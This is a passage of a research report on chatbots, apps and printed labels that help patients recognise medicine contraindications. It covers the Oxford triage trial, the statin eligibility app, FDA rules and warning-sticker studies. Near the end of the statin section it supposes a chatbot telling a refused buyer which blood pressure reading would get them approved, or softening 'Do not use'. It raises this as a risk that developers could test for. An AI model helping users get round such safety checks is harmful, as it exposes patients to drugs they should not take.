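The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as one about gallstones, and imagined being the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most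 of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

The table covers the first step of the task, identifying at least one relevant condition. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the control group's figure.

| Who or what identified a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
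| Models during conversations with participants | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participants after using a model | Less than 34.5% |
| Control group | 47% |

Accuracy in identifying the condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the models' replies, and by at least another 34 between those replies and the participants' final answers. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were relevant, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

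In the ibuprofen example, the first kind of loss would be an ulcer that the woman doesn't mention, and the second would be a warning that she reads but doesn't apply. The trial did not involve decisions about medicines, so each loss may be larger or smaller for such decisions. Participants left things out even though the scenario listed the patient's medical history, an advantage real patients don't have. But a person with real pain has more reason to describe it carefully than a participant paid £2.25 to act out a case.

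Participants in the trial chose the right level of care about 43% of the time whether or not they had used a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots made their decisions worse. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate its safety.

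### Newer models still tend to advise first

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old, and most of the evidence on newer ones comes from tests that didn't involve members of the public. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models chosen to resemble the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude of the time (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). They wrote four cases, each of which opened with a vague, misspelled message and revealed the danger later. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question.

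One case began "leg sore maybe pulled it". All three models gave advice for a strained muscle, including taking ibuprofen or acetaminophen, before asking about the risk of a blood clot. The patient later said that one calf had swollen after a long journey and that she used hormonal contraception. All three models then recognised a possible clot, so they already had the relevant medical knowledge when they gave their first advice.

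Hua and colleagues ran each case only once per model, so their counts do not show how often chatbots do this. Still, eight of the 12 first replies included at least three useful questions. These usually came after the advice, and a patient who gets a plausible answer may close the chat before reaching them.

*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) includes examples in which a model suggested an antidepressant without asking about drug allergies and discussed seizure medicines without asking about kidney function or other medicines.

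*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes chatbots' failure to ask questions to the way developers train language models. A model first learns to continue a text, which rewards building on what is there rather than noticing what is missing. Later training rewards answers that people find helpful. This explanation is plausible, but the limitation can't be fixed, because some newer models do ask. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, the leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked about one question per case when a fact was missing. Medical models almost never asked. A small Llama model usually asked four or more questions, but rarely the right one. The test gave models an explicit option to ask, which might make them ask more often than they would in an ordinary chat.

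### Warnings that lower trust

Chatbot companies show a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", below the conversation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings would help people decide when to rely on a chatbot for health information. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the standard warning or one of four sets of cards. The cards described either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models create those risks. All participants then read the same five health conversations.

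| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Standard line (116 people) | Risk cards (384 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fall in trust was statistically significant and larger when the cards were about health. The small difference in confidence was not significant. Explaining how the models work had no clear effect on trust or confidence.

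Among participants who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most and were surest of when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions, but this result is tentative because the researchers tested several such differences and measured knowledge with only two questions.

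The flat confidence result is not necessarily a failure, because people can feel confident and still decide badly, and some participants may have been too confident to begin with. But their comments suggest that many still lacked a plan. They often wrote that people should check important information, but rarely said what they would check or how.

The experiment can't show whether the standard line does any good, since every participant in the comparison group saw it. There is reason to doubt that it does, because "AI can make mistakes" appears under correct and incorrect answers alike and does not mention pregnancy, ulcers or blood thinners. The woman who asked about ibuprofen could believe it and still have no reason to think that the answer was wrong for her. The chatbot had made no factual mistake. A more useful line would state the assumptions behind the answer, such as "This assumes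 that you are not pregnant, have never had an ulcer and do not take a blood thinner." That sentence is effectively a precaution, and readers could still skip it or misread it.

General distrust could also lead someone to dismiss a chatbot's correct instruction not to take a medicine. Participants who saw the cards were less willing to share personal details with a chatbot, including the specifics of a health problem. If they acted on that reluctance, they would leave out even more of the facts that determine whether a drug is contraindicated. They also became more inclined to use a search engine for medical questions, which may not be a bad thing given the control group's results in the Oxford trial.

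### Asking a few questions first

The most direct remedy is for the chatbot to ask about pregnancy, ulcers and other medicines before it answers. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tested this idea at Google with people who had their own health questions. Eight of ten participants in the first study preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, so patients may accept more questions than designers assume.

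In the largest study, 130 people used both the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for details. The ordinary model asked no question in 90.1% of its first replies, while the trained version asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies. Participants found the trained version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which they would use in future. The researchers measured satisfaction but not accuracy, and the trained version also had a different screen layout.

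Conversations were modestly longer, averaging 4.5 turns instead of 3.7, and the difference came from questions about the cause of symptoms. But people may not answer a chatbot's questions. In another of the Google studies, the chatbot put its questions in the middle or at the end of long replies, and only one participant directly answered them. One person took them for "questions for me to ask myself". Designers then put the answer in a separate column so that the questions stood out. *CARE-Bench* (2026) also gives an example of a chatbot that put its most important question at the end of a long answer, where a dizzy patient could easily miss it.

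Some guidelines for chatbots nevertheless recommend putting questions at the end. For vague symptoms, *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, advises against asking several clarifying questions and allows one or two at the end only if necessary. This spares the user effort, but two questions would not cover even the three facts in the ibuprofen example. Asking everyone the same short list wouldn't work well either, because contraindications vary too much, as the German dataset showed, so the questions have to fit the medicine.

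Models also need to ask the right questions. Hua and colleagues repeated their cases with an instruction to ask about urgent matters before giving advice. First replies that gave self-care advice too early fell from nine to zero, and all 12 replies asked at least three useful questions. But one case involved a vomiting patient with diabetes, which she called a "sugar problem". When a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up before a scripted hint in one of three conversations without the instruction and none of the three with it.

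*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Developers may have to train models to ask, as Google did, or choose the questions for them. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a pharmacy system that uses a written procedure for allergies and contraindications, because models tend to take what customers tell them at face value. A fixed questionnaire goes further by requiring an answer to every item.

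Screening questions can also falsely reassure people. Someone who has answered three questions and is told to go ahead will reasonably think the chatbot has checked that the medicine is safe for her. She may then be less likely to read the leaflet than if it had asked nothing, even if it never asked about her kidneys. Users also can't report what they don't know, such as an early pregnancy.

### Reading a health record

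A chatbot with access to the woman's health record could find the ulcer and the blood thinner without relying on her memory, but it would still have to use that information. In *RxEval* (2026), a test of medicine choices based on patient records, two Gemini models chose a medicine listed in the patient's allergy field in a combined 137 cases. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the input prevented the mistake in 117 of them. The models apparently had the medical knowledge but overlooked the allergy in a long document. These figures cover only cases where the models had already made the mistake, so they do not show how common it is.

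A simple improvement would be for software to pull allergies, pregnancy, past illnesses and current medicines from the medical record and place them next to the question. This would not fix a record that is out of date. Records rarely include painkillers bought at a supermarket or a pregnancy that the patient hasn't reported. A caregiver, such as a daughter asking about her father's tablets, may also have connected her own record, in which case the chatbot would check the wrong person's history.

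A record may make an answer seem more personal and reliable than it is, though this effect seems untested. A dedicated health product can, however, give false reassurance. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 of its responses to variations on 60 written cases. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of emergencies, although it handled familiar ones such as strokes correctly. The test didn't use connected records, which might have helped with some cases.

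The privacy risk of giving a chatbot a full medical record is easier to see. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, points out that patients in England already paste diagnoses and medication lists into commercial chatbots, which aren't covered by the legal safeguards for National Health Service data. Up to 1.5 million people had opted out of the service's own data-sharing programme by May 2016. A full record would reveal much more than a pasted list, including details irrelevant to a question about a painkiller. Patients could reveal less by keeping a short summary of their allergies, serious illnesses and current medicines to paste in when needed. This might also work better than a long record if models miss details as they did in *RxEval*, but patients would have to keep the summary up to date.

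### Asking users to repeat the warning

Doctors and pharmacists sometimes ask patients to explain an instruction in their own words, a method called teach-back. A chatbot could do the same by asking, "Who should not take this medicine, and does that include you?" No study seems to have tested chatbots using teach-back for contraindications, so the evidence is indirect.

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to write down their thoughts after reading the risk cards, and the replies revealed misunderstandings that a rating scale would have missed. One person read an example in which a chatbot mentioned a user's age and concluded that the chatbot was secretly collecting data. Another thought that a chatbot could retrieve real people's medical records. The researchers found these errors when they read the replies afterwards, but a chatbot would have to spot and correct them during the conversation.

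Some evidence suggests that conversation improves understanding. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which some patients could ask GPT-3 questions about a heart procedure. They understood the procedure's risks significantly better than patients who went through the usual consent process with a doctor. But those patients were asking questions, not answering them, and had a good reason to take part. Someone who wants a painkiller at night may not want to write a sentence about stomach ulcers first. A chatbot could ask for this only when a medicine has serious contraindications, though it would then need to judge which answers matter.

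People who repeat a warning correctly may still not act on it, as HRA Pharma's account of two breast cancer patients in the Opill study suggests. The second half of the chatbot's question, about whether the warning applies to the user, is therefore more important than the first. But it helps only with warnings the chatbot has given. If the chatbot's answer leaves out ulcers, the woman with back pain can repeat it perfectly and still take the ibuprofen.

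## A web app that checks contraindications before selling a statin

AstraZeneca, which makes Crestor (rosuvastatin), has tested a web app that asks buyers about the facts that matter, applies fixed rules to their answers and refuses to sell to anyone who doesn't qualify. Chatbot users, by contrast, usually decide for themselves which facts to mention. Rosuvastatin is a statin, a type of drug that lowers LDL cholesterol and so reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Only about half of the people in the US who qualify for a statin take one, and every statin there still requires a prescription.

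### Why a label wasn't enough

By 2021, five attempts to get an over-the-counter statin approved in the US had failed, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy*. They failed mainly because companies couldn't show that the right people would choose the drug based on its label. The label did not reliably screen out people who were unlikely to benefit or who had a reason to avoid the drug.

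Merck tried three times, in 2000, 2004 and 2007, to get Mevacor (lovastatin) approved for over-the-counter sale, according to HBW Insight's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem*. Pfizer gave up on a low-dose over-the-counter version of Lipitor (atorvastatin) in 2015, after its trial failed to show that people would check their LDL cholesterol as directed and act correctly on the result.

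Steven Nissen, the Cleveland Clinic cardiologist who led the research on the app, blames the reliance on labels that most buyers don't read. But careful readers would have struggled too, because high cholesterol usually causes no symptoms and a label can't calculate whether someone needs a statin. That calculation combines age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other facts.

### How the app decides

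The app first tells users that they need recent cholesterol and blood pressure readings. They enter these along with their age, medical history and current medicines. Some also have to enter their waist size, the result of a blood test for inflammation or the result of a heart scan.

The app then applies the 2018 cholesterol guidelines of two US heart organisations and the warnings from a proposed Drug Facts label. It also estimates the user's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke.

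| Estimated ten-year risk | Result if nothing else rules the drug out |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Refusal |
| 5% to 7.5% | Approval only with another risk factor, such as a family history of heart disease |
| 7.5% to 20% | Approval |
| Above 20% | Refusal |

The app blocks the sale to anyone with a contraindication, whatever their risk. The user sees one of three results: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Not right for you". A later version changed "Not right for you" to "Do not use". Under AstraZeneca's plan, people who qualify would order the tablets online for home delivery, and shops would not stock them. Customers would have to answer a shorter set of questions before reordering.

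The app takes over most of the work that a label leaves to the reader. A man taking a medicine that interacts with rosuvastatin doesn't have to find that medicine in a list or judge how serious the interaction is, but he still has to report that he takes it. If he forgets, the app may approve him for rosuvastatin when he shouldn't take it.

The app also refuses people for opposite reasons. Someone with a 3% risk has little to gain from a statin, while someone with a 25% risk probably needs stronger treatment than the 5 mg tablets the app sells. The second person could take "Do not use" to mean that statins are dangerous for them, so the app needs to explain the reason and send them to a doctor.

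### Three wrong approvals among 500 people

For *Technology-Assisted Self-Selection of Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* (2021), Nissen's team recruited adults through advertisements. They sent 1,063 people a link to the app, and 500 of them used it and then visited a research site. A clinician assessed each participant remotely and entered verified test results and medical facts into the same app. Neither the clinician nor the participant knew the app's first result.

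The two results matched for 481 people (96.2%; confidence interval 94.1% to 97.7%), and for 96.4% of the 83 participants with limited literacy. The clinicians used the same software, so the study tested whether people could enter their own information correctly, not whether the software's rules were right.

Overall agreement is a weak measure here, as it was for Opill, because most participants did not qualify. The app and the clinicians refused the same 458 people, so an app that refused everyone would have agreed with the clinicians in at least 91.6% of cases.

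The app wrongly approved three of the roughly 461 people it should have turned away, which is less than 1%. However, it approved only 26 people in total, including those three. Cleveland Clinic reports that all three would have benefited from the drug anyway.

The app also wrongly refused 14 people. If all 14 should have been approved, it turned away more than a third of those who qualified. HBW Insight gives two examples of the mistakes that caused the mismatches. Some people said they took a statin when they didn't, and others overlooked a family history of heart disease. Both mistakes tend to lead to refusal, which fits the pattern of errors.

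About 19% of participants (95 people) gave at least one answer that differed from the clinician's, but only 19 people got the wrong result. Many of the others probably had another reason to be refused, so their mistake didn't change the result. Mistakes would matter more among people who were close to qualifying.

Neither this study nor the later trial seems to have a published error rate for people with contraindications. The most common reasons for refusal in 2021 included a low risk score and already taking a drug for cholesterol or triglycerides (another blood fat). People with a low risk score don't need the drug, but the score isn't a contraindication. If, say, 20 participants had a contraindication and all three wrong approvals were among them, the app would have wrongly approved 15% of them and still agreed with clinicians 96.2% of the time.

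### Six months of buying and taking the drug

The second trial, TACTiC, looked for people who were more likely to qualify and let them buy rosuvastatin for six months. Few of those who showed interest took part. *Novel Web Tool Determines Consumer Eligibility for OTC Statin* (Halsey, 2024) reports that the researchers considered 133,744 people, and 110,712 of them dropped out or failed an initial screening. The app told 10,332 (82%) of the 12,624 people who completed its assessment "Do not use", according to Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*. The rest could book a virtual visit with a clinician, and 1,196 joined the study.

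| | 2021 study | TACTiC (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 1,196 |
| Share with limited literacy | 16.6% | 4.1% |
| Whose results clinicians checked | People the app approved, referred or refused | Only people the app approved or referred |
| App's result matched the clinician's | 96.2% | 90.7% |

In TACTiC, the app and the clinician disagreed about roughly 110 people. Clinicians no longer checked the refusals, which had made up most of the agreement in 2021, and the remaining cases were harder, so the lower figure doesn't show that the app had got worse.

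TACTiC is poorly suited to measuring missed contraindications. The app refused people with a contraindication who answered correctly, so they left before the comparison with clinicians' assessments, while those who answered incorrectly could stay in. If clinicians had found five people the app missed, we couldn't tell whether that was five out of ten people with contraindications or five out of 500.

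Participants' LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5%. By the end of the treatment phase, their assessments matched the clinicians' in 98.1% of cases. Among the 910 people who qualified at every reassessment, counts of leftover pills suggested that they had taken about 95% of their doses. These figures show that people who got the drug generally took it, but they don't show that the app kept it from people it could harm.

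The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* lists serious adverse events in 27 participants (2.3%), including one sudden death. The researchers attributed none of them to the drug. Another 7.1% of participants stopped taking it because of adverse events, according to Cleveland Clinic (2024). TACTiC had no comparison group, so it can't show how many participants would have had the same problems without the drug, or how much better the app worked than a label. The failed applications suggest, though, that a label alone would have done worse.

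Only about 49 participants had limited literacy, far below the one-third share the FDA asked for in the Opill studies. The 2021 result for this group is encouraging, but it came from a study in which nearly everyone was refused. The app is also in English and needs an internet connection, which Nissen acknowledged could be a barrier in some communities (American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024)).

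AstraZeneca paid for both studies, and two of its employees helped with the first. The company has an interest in the outcome because Crestor competes with cheaper generics, and nonprescription sales would bring in new revenue. A Cleveland Clinic research centre coordinated the trial and independently reviewed the participants' results, which gives some protection against bias, but publishing the errors among people with contraindications would give more.

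Clinicians in both studies also worked from verified readings. A real customer could type in an old cholesterol result, guess their blood pressure or change an answer after a refusal.

### The FDA's rule on additional conditions

The FDA used to approve nonprescription drugs only if people could choose and use them correctly from the label alone. *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) allows a company to add a step that buyers must complete first, such as a questionnaire. In the FDA's example of an imaginary "Drug X", software calculates the buyer's risk of a serious side effect and uses the result to allow or block the sale.

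The company has to show that the label alone is not enough and that the extra step works. Trade reporters call the first requirement "fail-first", and HBW Insight's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take 'Fail-First' Step* notes that it would apply to the statin. Several companies and groups objected to having to prove a negative. The FDA replied that the evidence does not have to come from a failed label study, and that an unnecessary questionnaire would keep people from drugs they could use safely.

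Under the rule, the FDA also expects companies to guard against people who misrepresent themselves, for example by checking for bots, identifying each user or asking users to affirm that their answers are true. None of these measures would catch an honest buyer who doesn't know they have liver disease. The rule also lets caregivers complete the step for a child or an older adult.

The label still matters after the sale, because a husband might take his wife's statin without ever seeing the questionnaire. The FDA therefore requires a statement on the package, and its suggested wording includes "Do not take this drug without completing this step" (FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*). That warning works only if he reads and follows it, which is the weakness of labels that the app was supposed to overcome.

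Companies can sell prescription and nonprescription versions of the same drug at the same time. The FDA wants this because some patients can't use the technology. The industry group CHPA (2024) supports using technology but argues that competition from the prescription version will discourage companies from applying. The FDA estimates that the extra condition raises the core cost of developing a nonprescription drug from $31.1 million to $47.3 million, but expects the additional sales to be enough of an incentive.

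The rule was due to take effect in January 2025, but President Trump's freeze on new regulations delayed it (Livornese, 2025, *No ACNU Yet; Effective Date Delayed Again*). It came into force on 27 May 2025. By late November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug under it.

The statin's status is less clear. In October 2025, Paul Wardle, a consultant, told *Convergence* that AstraZeneca "is or will likely be the first to apply" (Hayes, 2025). The company does not appear to have announced an application since, and the April 2026 US label still classifies the statin as a prescription drug (AstraZeneca, *CRESTOR (rosuvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, 2026).

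A statin may be a difficult first case. At the meeting that Hayes covered, Theresa Michele, who directs the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, said the ideal candidate is a drug that needs no laboratory tests and has few interactions. Rosuvastatin buyers need a cholesterol test before they can complete the app's questions. Michele also warned companies against "cherry-picking" which warnings from the prescribing information to include, and an app can't screen for a contraindication that its designers left out.

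### Fixed rules and chatbots

Because the app uses fixed rules, it gives the same result whenever it receives the same answers, which even the newest model in DoseBench did not always do. Developers can also test the rules on either side of each cut-off, such as at risks of 4.9% and 5.1%, and know that the app will behave the same way after launch. A chatbot's answers may change whenever its maker updates the model.

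But each app covers one medicine and can answer only the questions its designers anticipated. A customer who asks whether her aching legs could be a side effect, or whether she can take ibuprofen for them, needs another source. Fixed rules also can't make a vague contraindication precise. A questionnaire can ask whether patients are allergic to the drug, but many couldn't judge whether they have "severe liver disease".

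A chatbot could handle open-ended questions while separate software decides eligibility using fixed rules. If someone asked whether they could take rosuvastatin, the chatbot would open the questionnaire, and the software would apply the rules to their answers. The chatbot could then explain the result but not change it. The FDA's rule might allow this, because it sets the questions and the qualifying answers but lets companies deliver the questionnaire through a website, a mobile app or an automated phone line. No published study seems to have tested this combination for checking contraindications.

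The chatbot could still cause errors before and after the rules run. It might not recognise that "how much Crestor do people usually start on?" comes from someone about to take a relative's tablets. It might turn "my liver tests were a bit off" into "no liver disease", so users should select their own answers instead of letting the chatbot fill them in. It might also soften "Do not use" to "check with your doctor", which is a reason to display the result in its original wording.

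A chatbot could also help people get around the rules. Someone whose estimated risk is 4.8% might ask which blood pressure reading would get them approved, and a chatbot trained to be helpful might tell them. Developers could test for this by having people try to get the drug after a refusal, then comparing how often they succeed with the chatbot and with the plain questionnaire.

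## Rewording warning stickers and redesigning patient leaflets

Few medicines come with software that checks a buyer's history, so most patients depend on the words on a bottle or leaflet. US pharmacies also put stickers with short warnings on prescription bottles. In July 2003, researchers showed eight common stickers to 251 patients at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana, and asked what each meant.

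Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and her colleagues published the overall results in 2006. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (2021), a review of 28 studies of label wording by Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, includes them. Most of the patients (84%) understood "Take with food", but only 7.6% understood a sticker that told them not to take dairy products, antacids or iron within an hour of the medicine.

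*Misunderstanding of prescription drug warning labels among patients with low literacy* (Wolf, Davis and colleagues, 2006) looked more closely at the 74 patients who read at or below a sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12).

| Sticker | Correct, out of 74 | One wrong interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Take with food" | 58 (78%) | Don't take food |
| "Do not chew or crush; swallow whole" | 35 (47%) | Chew it so that it dissolves |
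| "Do not drink alcoholic beverages when taking this medication" | 31 (42%) | Don't drink and drive |
| "For external use only" | 7 (9%) | Use extreme caution |
| Avoid "prolonged or excessive exposure" to sunlight | 4 (5%) | Don't leave the medicine in the sun |
| No dairy, antacids or iron "within one hour of this medication" | 0 | Don't take the medicine if you are allergic to dairy |

Subtracting these 74 from the full sample gives rough figures for the better readers. About 86% of them understood "Take with food" and about 11% understood the dairy sticker, so reading well helped little with the hardest sticker. The scoring was strict, though, because an answer had to cover every part of the message. Someone who mentioned milk but forgot iron tablets would have been marked wrong.

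Most of the eight stickers are directions for use and none names an illness, but patients made some of the same mistakes that people make with contraindications. The person who thought the dairy sticker was about allergy had turned an instruction about timing into a reason not to take the medicine. Someone with a milk allergy who read it that way might skip a drug they needed, and someone without the allergy might take it with milk.

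Wolf and Davis's team thought that poor readers often pick out one or two words they recognise and guess the rest. That would explain how "external" became "extreme" and how "do not chew" became "chew it up". This kind of reading is especially risky with contraindications, because missing the word "not" reverses the meaning. The pictures made some guesses worse. One patient thought the picture for "do not chew or crush" looked like someone who had swallowed a nickel.

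The stickers' colours also misled patients. Of the 74, 31 thought colour showed how serious a warning was, with red meaning danger, yellow meaning caution, and blue, white or green meaning only a recommendation. Those patients might have treated a prohibition on a white sticker as optional.

### Plainer words, with and without pictures

The same researchers then worked with patients and graphic designers to rewrite the stickers. The table gives two of their changes, then two from other studies that Maghroudi and colleagues reviewed. The grapefruit wording was suggested in one of those studies but not tested there.

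| Standard wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|
| "For external use only" | "Use only on your skin" |
| Avoid "prolonged or excessive exposure to direct and/or artificial sunlight" | "Limit your time in the sun" |
| "Do not chew or crush" | "Swallow this medication whole" |
| "Do NOT drink grapefruit juice along with this drug" | "Do not use grapefruit(juice) while taking this medicine" |

The grapefruit example matters most for contraindications. Only about half the people in a Dutch study understood the original wording, and "along with" could easily suggest that juice is fine an hour later. The suggested version covers the whole course of treatment, so it avoids the problem with the invented sumatriptan rewrite, where "together" obscured a 24-hour limit.

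Wolf, Davis and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Prescription Drug Warnings to Promote Patient Comprehension*, tested nine rewritten warnings on 500 patients at four clinics in Chicago and Shreveport. Each patient looked at three bottles with three stickers apiece. One bottle had the standard stickers, one had plain wording and one had plain wording with new pictures. Patients saw every warning in only one version, so they couldn't use the plain version to work out the standard one. Doctors who knew nothing about the patients judged their answers.

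Patients correctly interpreted 80.3% of the standard warnings, 90.6% of those in plain words, and 92.1% of those with both plain words and pictures. Plain wording therefore cut errors by about half. Adding pictures made no significant difference across all patients, but weaker readers' odds of a correct answer were about three times as high with pictures as with plain words alone. The confidence intervals were wide. At that ratio, if 80% of weaker readers understood the plain words alone, roughly 93% would understand them with pictures.

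The new wording may not explain all of the improvement, because the designers also removed colour and adjusted the type size, according to the trial's registration, Northwestern University's *Improving Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. Patients got their sets of bottles in rotation, not at random, which is a small weakness. Part of the funding came from Target, a retail chain that had an interest in the result because it had already introduced a redesigned prescription bottle.

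Some patients skipped stickers altogether when the interviewer asked what the labels meant. Michael Wolf recommends a limit of two per bottle in *Researchers Simplify Prescription Bottle Warnings* (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, 2010), because extra warnings distract from the essential ones. That is sensible for directions, but it leaves very little room for contraindications, of which sumatriptan has ten. A pharmacy that followed this advice would have to pick one or two, or use both stickers for directions and leave every contraindication to the leaflet. Fewer than a third of the 74 low-literacy patients in Shreveport said they read package inserts.

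### The crossed-out pregnant woman

Of the common warning stickers, only the pregnancy warning is plainly a contraindication. Accutane was the original brand of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Its packaging showed the warning as a red circle with a slash over the silhouette of a pregnant woman.

HealthDay's *A Dangerous Misconception* (2001) describes a survey in which 97 women of childbearing age said what they thought a crossed-out pregnancy symbol meant. Only 21% readily recognised it as a warning not to take the drug while pregnant or to get pregnant while taking it. More than a quarter thought the drug was a contraceptive, though CDC's *Continuing Need to Prevent Exposures During Pregnancy to Medications* (2001) gives that share as a third. The mistake is easy to make because the symbol on a packet of tablets could well mean "prevents pregnancy". It is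 also dangerous, because a woman who made it might stop using contraception while taking a drug that can damage a baby's brain and heart.

The women surveyed weren't Accutane patients, who should have had counselling from a doctor. The CDC accepted that the symbol could remind patients of a doctor's advice, and the manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, said its own data showed that people recognised the symbol easily. But almost four in ten of the women could think of situations where someone might share the drug. A teenager who gets capsules from her sister has had no counselling and has only the packaging to go by.

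By March 2000, the FDA had received reports of more than 2,000 pregnancies exposed to Accutane. There is no evidence that the symbol caused any of them. Many patients and doctors were also ignoring the advice on pregnancy tests and contraception.

Later studies mostly suggest that words solve the problem better than a new symbol. Mayhorn and Goldsworthy (2009), in *New and improved*, interviewed 2,773 people about 11 labels, including the existing symbol, four new ones and a text-only version. Without text, several of the new symbols did better than the existing one. But text alone did as well as a symbol with text, and both often passed the 85% US standard for warning symbols.

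Maghroudi and colleagues report a different result from a smaller analysis of 132 women, about 44 per version. In it, 76% understood the standard pregnancy warning, 79% understood a version in plainer words, and 94% understood the plainer words with a new picture. Most of the improvement came from adding the new picture. Wolf said the old one looked like an olive. With so few women per version, the true gap could easily be several points smaller, so the larger study is a better guide to pictures in general. The two results could also both be right if some drawings are much better than others.

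Age and familiarity may also matter. In *Pictogram comprehension and medication-use literacy among undergraduate students*, 99.2% of 637 students correctly interpreted a pictogram meaning "do not take if pregnant". This is far higher than the 21% among the women in 2001, but the students were taking a test about medicine pictograms, while the women were looking at a box with unspecified contents.

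A good average score can also conceal a minority of dangerous misreadings when the warning is a symbol. In *Interpretation of Pharmaceutical Warnings Among Adolescents*, Goldsworthy, Schwartz and Mayhorn (2008) tested four symbols on 200 teenagers and counted "critical confusion", meaning misreadings that could lead to harm, separately from ordinary errors. The symbol then in use came close to its accuracy target but exceeded the limit for critical confusion. The teenagers' favorite symbol was not the one they understood best, and at least one written statement made the whole label seem less serious.

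Few of the teenagers realised that the warning also applied to someone who "may become pregnant" until the label spelled it out. A girl who correctly reads the symbol as "not for pregnant women" may think it doesn't apply to her because she isn't pregnant, but she could be at risk if she becomes pregnant next month.

### From 1,923 words to one page

Stickers have to be short to fit on bottles, but Medication Guides are often too long. Yang and colleagues describe a study of 185 FDA-approved guides with a mean length of 1,923 words, which takes about eight minutes to read. The reading level was around grades 10 to 11, and the researchers rated only one guide as suitable for patients. The guides in Kraishan's newer collection have a lower median grade of 8.7, so guides may have become easier to read, although the two studies used different readability formulas.

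The 449 patients tested on such guides averaged 52.7% even though they could look at the text while they answered, so patients are unlikely to do better at home a month later. Patients with low literacy scored 23.7 points lower than those with adequate literacy.

Drug companies' own patient surveys were only a little more encouraging. Across 66 surveys submitted to the FDA, an average of 63.8% of patients knew the main risk of their medicine, and 20 surveys reached the 80% target. Companies were more likely to reach it when the drug also had other safety measures, such as extra counselling, so the guide may account for only part of what those patients knew.

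For medicines without a guide, patients may get only a sheet from the pharmacy. Researchers sent people posing as patients to fill prescriptions for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and metformin, a diabetes drug, at 365 pharmacies. About 6% received nothing in writing. Only 3.0% of the lisinopril sheets and 0.3% of the metformin sheets met at least 80% of the criteria for useful information.

Shortening the text helps people understand it. In a randomised trial with 1,397 adults, people who read either of two one-page prototypes understood the information better than those who read a four-page Medication Guide. One prototype had its text in bubbles and the other resembled a Drug Facts label, and they worked about equally well. But people who read a single page were no better at using the information to decide what to do.

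That second result is the one that matters for contraindications, because a contraindication is only useful if the patient applies it before the first dose. Suppose a shorter sheet raises the share of kidney patients who know that "people with kidney disease should not take this" from 60% to 80%. If just as many of them take the drug as before, the sheet has improved their test scores without protecting them.

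Shorter text might still change decisions, since the trial's applied questions may have been too few or too easy to detect a difference. Comprehension scores can also understate how safely people choose, as they seem to have done with Opill's breast cancer warning. A rise in comprehension is a poor substitute for observing people's decisions.

Anyone shortening a leaflet must also decide how much to explain. Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, randomly gave 1,119 adults with rheumatoid arthritis or related conditions different versions of a sheet about a fictitious drug. Extra explanation of the warnings and side effects lowered their understanding of the side effects. Sweden's regulator, by contrast, wants leaflets to explain why each contraindication matters. An explanation could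 persuade someone to take a contraindication seriously, or the added text could make the contraindication easier to miss. The experiment doesn't show which happens, because it measured understanding of side effects.

### Finding the warning, understanding it and avoiding harm

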